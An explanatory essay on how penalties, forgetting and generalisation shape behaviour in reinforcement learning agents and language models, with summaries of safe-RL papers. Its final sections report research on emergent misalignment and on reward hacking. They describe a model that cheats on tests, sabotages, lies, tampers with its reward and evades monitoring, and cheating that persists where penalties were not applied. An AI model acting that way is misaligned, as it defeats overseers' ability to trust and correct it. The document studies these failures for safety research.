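Practice may also partly explain a high score. Developers can generate games as well as grid puzzles, and we can't tell from a score alone how much of this practice Astra's training included. The Foundation keeps its main test games private and has ARC Prize partners agree not to retain them, although it accepts that some may leak over time. But even a model that had practised on thousands of games would have to work out what the keys do in this one.

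The Foundation does not regard Astra as a general intelligence. It points out that the games are deterministic, so an action in a given situation always has the same effect, and closed-ended, with a fixed goal and a limited set of moves. One try is therefore enough to learn what a key does. By contrast, a kettle is only sometimes hot, so touching it once without being burned does not show that it is safe. The scoring also penalizes danger only through the extra actions it causes, so a model that loses a life to one hazard and then to a similar one may still score well if it finishes the level quickly.

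## Do reinforcement learning agents stop repeating a catastrophe?

The models that mastered the grid games learned the rules in context, while their weights stayed fixed. A robot that learns from penalties by trial and error stores what it learns in its weights, which keep changing as long as it trains. Researchers have known since 2016 that such an agent can learn to avoid a catastrophe, succeed for a while, and then start causing it again.

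### How avoiding a danger leads to forgetting it

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) traces this relapse to the agent's own success. The paper studies deep Q-networks (DQNs), which do Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. A DQN stores its recent experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, new experiences replace the oldest ones.

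Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 steps. If 1 step in 20 is dangerous early in training, the buffer holds 500 dangerous steps, and an update that samples 32 steps will usually include one or two of them. The penalties lower the agent's estimates for the dangerous actions, so it avoids them. Once only 1 step in 10,000 is dangerous, the buffer holds about one dangerous step, and only about one update in 300 includes it.

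Training keeps adjusting the weights to fit the safe steps. The same weights produce the estimates for the dangerous actions, so those estimates drift, and almost nothing corrects them. Eventually the agent may estimate that a dangerous action is the best one available. It takes the action, suffers the catastrophe, refills its buffer with examples of it, and learns again to avoid the action. This is catastrophic forgetting within a single task.

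A bigger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the experience. Keeping every experience only delays the forgetting, because the dangerous steps become a smaller and smaller share of the total. A table of estimates doesn't forget this way, because its entry for touching the stove changes only when the robot touches the stove again. An animal that avoids a danger also stops getting reminders of it, but it can keep avoiding the danger for a long time.

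Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player on a hill can step left or right and earns more the higher up she stands, but if she goes too far she falls off and the game ends. The best policy is to climb nearly to the edge and then step back. A DQN soon learned to play well, but with more training it began always moving right and kept falling. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of catastrophes, although a perfect player would never drop the pole.

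### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. This fear model has two stores of its own, one for the states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one for safe states. It trains on equal numbers from each, so half of its examples are dangerous however rare catastrophes become. The agent then subtracts the fear model's output from the target that Q-learning aims for:

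y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Here y is the target, and the first two terms are those of ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 1. The last term is new:

- F(s′) is the fear model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the next state will soon lead to catastrophe.
- λ, the fear factor, sets how much that probability counts.

In Adventure Seeker, a step could earn at most 1 point. λ was 40, so moving to a place with a 50% chance of a fall lowered the target by 20 points before the player had fallen.

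| Game | Catastrophe | Intrinsic fear compared with a plain DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | All agents stopped falling within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping the pole or leaving the screen | Much better performance |
| Seaquest | Losing a life | Higher score, similar number of catastrophes |
| Asteroids | Losing a life | Higher score, fewer catastrophes |
| Freeway | Getting hit by a car | Learned to score, which the plain DQN never did |

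The Seaquest result shows a limit of any penalty that an agent can weigh against rewards, which is that the agent may accept the penalty to earn more reward. Lipton and colleagues suspect that their agent learned to lose lives in exchange for points.

The warning also has to come early enough. In some Cart-Pole runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. Looking 20 moves ahead gave the agent time to correct its course. This may be why the simpler remedy of training the DQN more often on its past catastrophes did not improve its performance.

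Fear could make an agent too cautious, but Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward it loses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, then fear lowers the average reward by at most λε, where λ is the weight of the fear penalty. The method requires someone to tell the agent which states are catastrophes.

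Ten years later, researchers still design systems to counter the same mechanism. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a network trained to predict danger can forget earlier kinds of failure as unsafe events become rare, so the paper's method keeps unsafe examples in a separate store.

Agents can also return to danger because they underestimate it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) studies agents that estimate future harm separately from reward and try to keep it under a limit. Suppose two actions both have a true harm of 10, but the agent's estimates are 8 and 12. The errors cancel out on average, but an agent trying to reduce harm picks the action with the estimate of 8. Repeated over many updates, this choice makes dangerous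 places look safer than they are. In two standard algorithms, the estimates were consistently well below the actual harm.

Gao and colleagues gave their agent a memory of unsafe states and raised the estimated safety penalty for any state that resembled them. In simulated navigation tasks, this greatly reduced violations of the limit on that penalty, and in four running tasks the average penalty stayed under the limit throughout training. Adding the same extra penalty to every state worked less well, so the benefit came from identifying dangerous states rather than from general caution. But the memory is biased toward recent experiences, so it isn't a permanent record.

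### When a person blocks the mistakes

Some catastrophes must not happen even once, and an agent that learns by trial and error can't ensure that alone. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, proposed having a person stop the agent just before the harmful act. In their example, when an agent tries to step into lava, the overseer cancels the step and gives the agent the penalty it would have received for falling in.

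In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human oversight of reinforcement learning agents on three Atari games. They defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked actions that would cause one. A network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, then took over.

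The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame.

For comparison, a human blocked other agents' catastrophic actions only at the start. After that, the agents could cause catastrophes and received a penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. Catastrophes became rare, but their rate seemed to level off above zero.

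These agents may keep attempting a catastrophe by chance, because they draw their actions at random from the policy's probabilities and even a good policy occasionally produces a bad action. They may also forget what they learned. To find out whether chance or forgetting was responsible, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the blocked Pong agent attempted a catastrophe under four conditions. The agent either sampled its actions from the policy or always took the most probable one, and it either kept learning or had its learning rate set to zero.

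| Attempted catastrophes per game | Still learning | Learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

When the agent stopped choosing actions at random, it attempted the catastrophic action more often, about once in 13 games instead of once in 80. This suggests that chance was not the main cause. The rate fell only when the agent stopped learning, and it fell then even if the agent still chose at random, so further learning was damaging what the agent had already learned. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

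The increase without random choice may occur because an agent that always takes its most probable action receives no penalty for the bad action until that action becomes the most probable. An agent that chooses at random will sometimes try the bad action while its probability is still low, and the penalty pushes the probability back down.

Setting the learning rate to zero prevents forgetting but also stops the agent from learning anything else. Blocking can also fail. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and collect more points. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the scene looked different and the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's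 training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.

Human overseers also face a shortage of examples. The Pong Blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. An untrained agent attempted one every 166 observations, so a person reviewing each observation in 0.8 seconds needed a little over four hours to collect them. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

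### A list of forbidden acts

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) starts from the example of a toddler who touches a hot stove once. When the paper's agent makes a catastrophic mistake, it stores the state and the action in a list, and a "shield" then prevents it from taking that action in that state again. The list is kept outside the network's weights, so later training can't erase it.

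The shield was tested on a grid where some squares might contain lava. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. The agent with the shield never repeated a mistake, and it was the only one to find the best policy. All the others, including several designed for safety, repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. The most cautious of them made very few mistakes in the long run because they hardly moved.

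When ten agents shared one list, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate lists. The list was still useful when the goal moved. With three possible goals, the shielded agent found the best policy after 30,000 steps on average, while agents using the other methods all ended up standing still.

But the test favoured keeping a list of past mistakes, because the agents couldn't see the lava. They received only a code for the arrangement they were in, which Shperberg and colleagues chose so that nothing learned about lava on one square would apply to another. An agent that could recognise lava wouldn't need to step into it on every square to learn to avoid it.

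A list of catastrophes to avoid carries over to any agent or task that describes situations in the same way, but it doesn't cover situations with new descriptions. A robot that records exact positions could touch the stove again with its hand a millimetre further left. If it recorded only "hot object within reach", it would also avoid a hot kettle after one burn, but only because the description already contained the concept.

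Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the list with a network that predicts which other acts are catastrophic. The network could generalise, but it could also forbid harmless acts or miss a past mistake, which the list would still block. The agent would still have to know which act to put on the list. If a car skids off an icy road, the mistake may have been driving too fast several seconds earlier. In the experiments, the researchers told the agent which act was to blame.

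Newer systems try to avoid needing an exact match. *Learning From Failures* (2026) describes a system that stores robot episodes that ended in a fall or a collision. It searches them for states similar to the current one and uses the matches to steer the robot away from risky actions. How widely it can apply a past failure depends on how it measures similarity.

A safety filter can also work without any previous crashes, but it needs a definition of what counts as safe. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter checks whether a simulated car could still reach a condition known to be safe, such as a complete stop. If not, the filter overrides the car's chosen action. This works in continuous environments where the car is never in exactly the same state twice.

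None of these safeguards proves that the agent itself has learned to avoid the danger. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) warn in *SafeAdapt* that a shield may hide forgetting instead of preventing it. The blocked Pong agent, for example, kept attempting catastrophes that the Blocker stopped, and removing the Blocker would have shown how much the agent had forgotten.

### Familiar dangers in new places

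An agent can also remember what it has learned but fail to apply it in a new setting. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested this by training DQNs on a limited number of small grid layouts, then testing them on new layouts with no further learning. Every grid contained one lava square and one goal, and only the positions changed.

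Agents that performed perfectly on the training layouts still walked into lava on some new ones, even after training on 1,000 layouts. When they failed, they often entered the lava instead of running out of time, which would have been harmless. They had apparently learned what to do in particular layouts more than they had learned that lava is dangerous.

Two changes made such catastrophes much rarer. The first was averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks, which reduced the effect of any single network's error. The second was adding a classifier that blocked actions it predicted would be catastrophic. But with more than 100 training layouts, the classifier also seemed to block too many safe actions, and the agent reached the goal less often.

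Averaging hardly helped in CoinRun, a game in which the player has to jump over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because the delay between mistake and harm is longer. In the grids, the agent enters the lava one step after choosing the wrong direction, while in CoinRun it lands in the lava several steps after a bad jump and cannot change course in mid-air.

Disagreement among the CoinRun agents helped predict a catastrophe, so a system could use it as a signal to ask a person for help. But it was most useful for predicting one step ahead and when the agents had trained on only ten levels. It was less useful for predicting ten steps ahead, which would have left more time to act.

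More varied training may solve part of the problem, as it did for the networks that learned to use "jump" in new commands. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents trained on 10,000 grids generalised perfectly to new ones, though it didn't measure safety separately. Few people would let a real robot learn by having accidents in thousands of kitchens, but a simulator could provide the variety if its dangers were realistic enough.

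In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), Zhang, Cheung and colleagues trained agents in varied environments where failure did no real damage, then moved them to a new one where failure mattered. The agents learned to estimate how uncertain they were about the effects of their actions, and in the new environment they avoided actions that might end in catastrophe. They failed less often and earned more reward than agents trained with other methods, in tasks that included driving and handling objects.

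The result still depends heavily on the earlier training. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a safety policy trained in advance takes control whenever the agent gets close to danger. With one such policy, the agent made no mistakes in three runs, but with the worst it made more than 25. In the cart-balancing task, every mistake came after the safety policy had taken over, so it took over too late. The policy had probably had little practice in those situations.

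### When the task changes

A household robot would have to learn new jobs without forgetting what it knows about hazards such as stoves. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, and then do all three again. In every task, a mug of coffee stood in the way and the arm had to avoid tipping it.

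One of the agents used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method that seeks reward while keeping expected harm under a limit. When the task changed from the tap to the button, the agent tipped the mug much more. The first time, this might have been because the arm had never practised reaching for the button around a mug. But it happened again when the button task returned, after the agent had already learned it. This suggests that the agent had forgotten how to protect the mug.

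Coursey and colleagues also tested a remedy based on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes it costly to change weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It adds this term to the loss:

(c / 2) · Σ mᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ is the current value of a weight, wᵢ* is its value after the earlier task, mᵢ measures how important the weight was to that task, and c sets the strength of the protection. Their version, Safe EWC, also subtracts five times the harm from the reward.

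With Safe EWC, harm did not jump when the task changed, and total harm was a little over a third of CPO's. But the arm completed its task only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that seldom completes its task has fewer chances to spill coffee, so the lower harm is weak evidence that it retained the rule while working.

The trade-off was milder for a simulated running robot that had to stay under a speed limit while losing and regaining its legs. Safe EWC caused less harm than CPO, earned slightly more reward, and forgot much less of how to run. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) had already found that CPO forgets more than an agent with ordinary EWC. Coursey and colleagues also tried protecting the weights behind safe behaviour while leaving those behind unsafe behaviour free to change, but this barely reduced speeding.

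Anisimov and colleagues wanted a guarantee that an agent would still avoid earlier hazards after retraining. They trained an agent to cross a small frozen lake without falling through any holes, used three different methods to retrain it on a lake with the holes in different places, and then returned it to the first lake. The agent's input indicated which lake it was on. All three methods produced agents that crossed the second lake perfectly, but the agents' performance on the first lake differed greatly.

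| Method of retraining | Safe attempts on the first lake | Average reward there (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 0 |
| EWC | 60% | 0.3 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.9 |

SafeAdapt calculates how far each weight can move before the agent might choose a dangerous step on the first lake. After every update, it returns any weight that has passed its limit to that limit.

If a position has M safe moves and the network gives them a combined probability above M / (1 + M), its most probable move must be safe. With three safe moves, the threshold is 3/4. Above it, at least one safe move has a probability greater than 1/4, while the unsafe moves together have less than 1/4. SafeAdapt's guarantee holds because it keeps the combined probability of the safe moves above the threshold in every dangerous position, and the agent always takes its most probable move.

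A second test showed that agents can behave safely even when they have forgotten some of their safety training. Agents had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After retraining, even agents without SafeAdapt never picked a poisoned apple in the original task. On average, these agents would have made an unsafe choice in about 7% of the dangerous positions, but their usual routes didn't pass through those positions.

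These results give some support to Sutton's view that better algorithms can preserve old lessons while a network learns new ones. So far, the evidence for a full guarantee comes from tiny grid worlds. SafeAdapt needs a complete list of the dangerous moves and protects the agent only from those listed. On larger lakes it kept its perfect safety record, but on the largest the agent did slightly worse on the new task.

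Developers cannot easily predict which lessons an agent will forget when it is trained on a new task. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that nobody has yet quantified how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks. For now, developers have to test the retrained agent on the old dangers, including those its usual routes avoid.

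## What a penalty changes in a language model, and how far the change spreads

If training penalises one answer, a language model will give another, but the penalty doesn't specify which. The model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, whereas an agent in a grid world that gives up one move has only a few others to choose from.

### How one penalty moves the probabilities

A language model gives every option a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the probability of option i is

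pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning method for such a policy, changes the scores so as to raise the logarithm of the probability of a rewarded choice, or lower it for a penalised one. If the model chose option k, that logarithm is

log pₖ = zₖ − log Σ exp(zⱼ)

Raising zₖ by a tiny amount d raises the first term by d and the second by pₖd, a net gain of (1 − pₖ)d. Raising the score of another option j affects only the second term, which grows by pⱼd and makes option k less likely. A penalty of 1 reverses both effects, so with step size η the scores change as follows:

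zₖ ← zₖ − η(1 − pₖ)

zⱼ ← zⱼ + η pⱼ, for every other option j

Suppose a robot with this kind of policy is in a kitchen where the stove and the kettle are both hot. It touches the stove and receives one penalty, with η = 1.

| | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the stove | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.44 |
| Touch the kettle | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.44 |
| Leave both alone | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.12 |

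The kettle gains most of what the stove loses, because it was already the likelier alternative. The robot's chance of burning itself falls only from 90% to 88%. After a second penalty for touching the stove, the probabilities become 0.23, 0.64 and 0.13, so the robot now touches the kettle almost two times in three. A penalty makes the penalized action less likely, but the probabilities the robot already had, called its prior, determine which actions replace it. Penalties for touching the kettle would eventually correct this, but only after more burns.

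A reward is more specific than a penalty. If the robot left both things alone and received a reward of 1, the probability of that choice would rise from 0.10 to 0.31 in one step. But the robot must make the right choice before anyone can reward it, and at first it does so only one time in ten.

Because of the factor 1 − pₖ, a penalty also has little effect on an option whose probability is close to 100%. If two options have probabilities of 99% and 1%, penalizing the likelier one reduces its probability to 98.98%.

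So far, each score has been a separate number, but a network computes many scores from the same weights. Suppose the stove and the kettle are in different rooms. In each room, the robot either touches the object, with a probability of 60%, or leaves. The score for leaving stays fixed. If the score for touching depends on one weight for hot things, a burn on the stove lowers that weight by 0.4, and the probability of touching falls to 50% in both rooms. If each object has its own weight, the probability of touching the kettle stays at 60%.

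The general rule uses gradients. Let g(a, s) be the list of rates at which the log probability of act a in situation s rises with each weight. A small penalty for that act changes the log probability of another act a′ in situation s′ by approximately

−η g(a, s) · g(a′, s′)

If the two acts depend on the same weights in the same way, the product of the lists is positive and penalizing one act makes both less likely. If they depend on different weights, the product is near zero and the penalty barely affects the other act. If the product is negative, as it can be when the stove and the kettle are alternatives in the same kitchen, the penalty makes the other act more likely.

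### Training on wrong answers alone

If a model's prior is good, penalties alone might be enough. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, which uses "negative reinforcement" to mean penalties. They trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 7,500 problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight answers, and a program scored each one +1 if right and −1 if wrong. One version of each model learned only from the wrong answers and another only from the right ones. For comparison, the researchers also used standard methods that learn from both, including PPO.

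They measured the results with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 shows how reliably the model gets an answer right, and pass@256 shows whether the right answer is still among the things it might say. To estimate pass@k, they drew n answers to a problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

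1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The table shows results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two tests. MATH covers the same kind of problems as the training set, and AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

| | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
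| Wrong answers penalised | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Right answers rewarded | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

The model that learned only from penalties was never rewarded for a right answer, yet on MATH it did nearly as well on the first attempt as the model trained with PPO. It also kept producing varied answers. The model that learned only from rewards improved on the first attempt, but its answers became less varied, and with four or more attempts at each MATH problem it did worse than before training. The pattern was the same on a third test, AMC23, where the penalised model solved every problem with 256 attempts and the rewarded one solved 92.5%. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less reliable, since that test has only 30 problems and the penalised model solved just two more than the untrained one.

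Zhu and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation like the kitchen one, except that theirs also multiplies every change by the probability of the penalised token, because it uses the probability instead of its logarithm. A reward makes one answer more likely and all others less likely, including other correct ones, whereas a penalty makes one answer less likely and spreads the lost probability over the rest in proportion to how likely they already were. Every token in a wrong answer is penalised, even the sensible ones, but the factor 1 − pₖ keeps the effect small for tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as those that follow from ordinary grammar.

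The MATH results suggest that the penalties added little to the model's knowledge. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it could solve 96.9% of them both before and after training. Training did change how often its first answer was right.

An experiment with the other model, Qwen3-4B, makes the role of the prior clearer. This model had already learned to reason at length in a "thinking" mode, which the researchers switched off. Training with penalties alone brought its first-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieved with thinking on. Training with rewards alone did not improve the score. It reinforced what the model did most often with thinking off, which didn't bring out the reasoning ability the model already had.

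Penalties for one set of problems therefore improved answers to problems the model had never practised. This effect spread further than Turner's argument about prohibitions would suggest. But both sets were maths problems, and the model had a good alternative, unlike the kitchen robot, whose second choice was the kettle.

Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on penalties alone, so the penalties did not fully protect what the model already knew. Giving right answers a reward one-tenth the size of the penalty prevented the decline and produced some of the best scores, including 56.7% on AIME with 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues tested mainly Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and models that start out weaker at reasoning might gain less.

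### What a wrong answer can teach

A long wrong answer may contain ten good steps and one bad one. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could learn from the good steps by imitating wrong reasoning instead of being penalised for it. A Qwen model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the official one. They then trained other models to reproduce either the right solutions or an equal number of wrong ones.

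The two groups of models did about equally well overall on mathematics. On tests of general reasoning outside mathematics, the models that had copied wrong solutions scored 12 percentage points higher on average. For the model with 7 billion weights, the scores were 66.2% and 51.4%.

Tian and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of wrong solutions. Correct solutions tend to follow a few templates, which a model can learn as shortcuts. Wrong solutions fail in many different ways while still containing valid reasoning, so the model learns more slowly from them but picks up habits that work on other problems.

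However, many of the "wrong" solutions may have been correct. Another model classified the errors in mathematics and attributed 2,599 of the 3,660, or 71%, to the evaluation system, such as a mistake in the official answer or a program that misread the solution. In a second experiment, the models copied solutions to general-knowledge questions, where only 23% of the errors were of this type. The advantage of wrong solutions on unfamiliar tests, in this case mathematics, was then only about 2 points, and it disappeared in the two largest models. The comparison isn't exact, because the subjects differ too, but it suggests that part of the large effect came from sound reasoning that had been labeled wrong.

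Nobody told these models that the solutions were wrong, so they did not learn to avoid anything. But the result supports Sutskever's complaint that a low score discourages the sensible steps along with the bad one.

Some mistakes are also more informative than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with rewards for wrong answers whose reasoning other models judged to be sound. These answers mostly applied a false fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument, while ordinary wrong answers mostly contained errors of logic.

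The researchers then paired each convincing mistake with a correct answer and trained other models to prefer the correct one. The method they used, direct preference optimisation, tracks a margin m:

m = β [ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − log(π(x) / π₀(x)) ]

Here y is the correct answer and x the wrong one. π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets how strongly the margin counts. The size of each update is proportional to 1 / (1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, and 0.018 once m reaches 4. A model soon learns to reject an obvious mistake, and the pair then changes it very little, while a plausible mistake keeps producing updates for longer.

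The table gives average scores over seven tests for models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.4 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
| Right answers paired with plausible wrong ones | 39.9 | 32.7 | 24.8 |
| Right answers paired with ordinary wrong ones | 38.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Imitating wrong reasoning | 37.9 | 31.9 | 23.4 |

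Plausible mistakes were the only kind that helped all three models, but they added 0.2 to 0.6 points, well below the 2.03% improvement in the paper's abstract. Effects beyond mathematics were mixed. The larger Qwen model improved from 85.7% to 90.4% on school science questions but fell from 39.9% to 36.4% on graduate-level ones. Imitating wrong reasoning, as Tian and colleagues had done, lowered every model's average, so its benefits may not hold once a model has been through reinforcement learning.

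Di and colleagues' stronger finding is that badly chosen mistakes can do harm. A robot learning about heat might learn most from being burned by something that looks safe, such as a pan that has just come out of the oven.

### From insecure code to general misconduct

These experiments measured whether models solved problems. Other researchers have studied whether training a model on one kind of behavior changes its behavior in general. The clearest result comes from training models to do something bad.

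In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

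The trained model also changed in ways unrelated to code. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it might answer that AI should enslave humanity. When a user complained about her husband, it might suggest having him killed. On eight open-ended questions, the trained model gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

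Betley and colleagues ran control experiments to test what the model had picked up from the code. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Since the flaws in the code were identical, the code alone can't explain the change. The researchers suspect that the apparent intention matters, because secretly giving a customer dangerous code is malicious, while writing it for a lesson is helpful. In a further control, models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad malice.

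This is good evidence that a language model can learn a general trait from narrow examples. Insecure code and advice about a marriage have no words in common, so a model that connects them must represent something more abstract, such as bad faith towards the person asking. Work that Betley and colleagues review also supports this, since training on insecure code strengthened a feature inside the model that the researchers labelled a "toxic persona", which then became active on ordinary questions. In other experiments, suppressing patterns of this kind reduced the misconduct, so they seem to help cause it.

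The trait was still partly tied to the form of the training data. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as code, the models misbehaved more often, and some that had seemed normal before began to misbehave. They also trained models on number sequences that a model had written under instructions to be evil, which often included numbers such as 666. These models gave the most harmful answers when the format of the question resembled the training data.

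*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training, so that the model loses good behaviour more than it learns bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues ran a related test on a base model, which had no safety training to lose. Training on insecure code made it misbehave far more often than training on secure code did, so erosion can't be the whole explanation. The result is harder to interpret than the original one, because the trained base model answered everything with code. The researchers had to put their questions inside a small web program, where an answer could count as both insecure code and misconduct.

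The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They accept that such answers may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. But other teams have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports.

The models in these experiments learned by imitating bad examples, without any penalty. The results show how widely training can affect conduct, but they don't show that a penalty for bad conduct would improve it just as widely. The effects of good examples do seem to spread. According to studies that Betley and colleagues cite, a short round of training on harmless examples greatly reduced the misconduct, even when the examples came from one narrow and unrelated subject. When researchers mixed insecure code with secure code, at least 75% of the mixture had to be insecure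 to cause the misconduct.

### Corrections that reach only some settings

Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples themselves, but a model can also learn misconduct through reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the developers intended. For instance, a programming model might change the tests that check its work instead of fixing the program.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 study in which Anthropic told a pretrained model some ways to game its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and its misconduct spread to deception and sabotage, though it had not been trained to do either.

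Anthropic then tried to correct the model with further training based on human feedback. The model behaved better in ordinary conversation but continued to misbehave in more complex work such as programming. Testing it only in conversation would have suggested that the correction had worked.

According to the headline of The Decoder's article, strict instructions not to cheat made the sabotage and lying more likely. If the instructions forbid cheating but the rewards still favour it, the model practises breaking a rule on purpose. This resembles the contrast between secretly insecure code and insecure code written for a class. So training on the same act can have different effects depending on how the surrounding text presents it.

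A model can learn from rewards to misbehave only in some situations. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a later model, about the size of Anthropic's Opus models, that was trained on 80 environments its developers knew to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. But it behaved well in tests that didn't have a clear grader, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem. It seems to have learned to pursue the reward by any available means, which is a general disposition but a narrower one than malice.

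A penalty can also fail to reduce the fault it targets. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that a penalty made a model mention a fault less often but did not make the fault less common.

### What decides between suppression and a changed disposition

A disposition is a tendency that shows up across many situations. Gradient descent can correct a disposition unevenly even when the model isn't hiding anything. Suppose the score for cheating is the sum of a general weight, which applies in every setting, and a weight for the particular setting. The score for behaving well is fixed at 0. The score for cheating starts at 2 in every setting, so the model cheats 88% of the time.

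If developers penalise cheating only in conversation, each penalty lowers the general weight and the conversation weight by the same amount, because both contributed equally. Once the score in conversation has fallen by 6, to −4, the model cheats there less than 2% of the time, and penalties become too rare to change the weights much more. But the general weight has fallen by only 3, so the score in a programming task is −1, and the model still cheats there 27% of the time.

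Penalising cheating in more varied settings would help. If developers penalise it equally in n settings, every penalty lowers the general weight, but only one in n lowers the weight for any particular setting. The score in an unfamiliar setting then falls by n / (n + 1) as much as in the settings used for training. With nine settings this is 90%, and the model in the same example would cheat in a new setting about 3% of the time. Real networks are far more complicated, but the calculation shows why a penalty applied in one setting can suppress an output there and leave much of the disposition in place. Suppressed behaviour can also return in animals, although the causes may differ.

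The calculation assumes that one general weight contributes to cheating in every context. Whether a network has anything like this weight depends on how it represents cheating. The "toxic persona" feature is a candidate because it affects answers on many subjects, and a penalty that weakened it should improve all of them. If a model instead has a separate mechanism for each kind of misconduct, as Kumar and colleagues' account of fractured representations would predict, even penalizing many kinds will reduce only those kinds.

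A penalty also has to make the disposition less useful for earning reward. The reward seeker could gain by behaving well where a grader might catch it cheating, and cheating elsewhere. Penalties for the cheating that developers detect would favour that policy as much as they favour honesty, and might favour it more if detection is poor. The result then depends on which of the two the model was already more likely to learn, much as the robot's next move depended on its prior.

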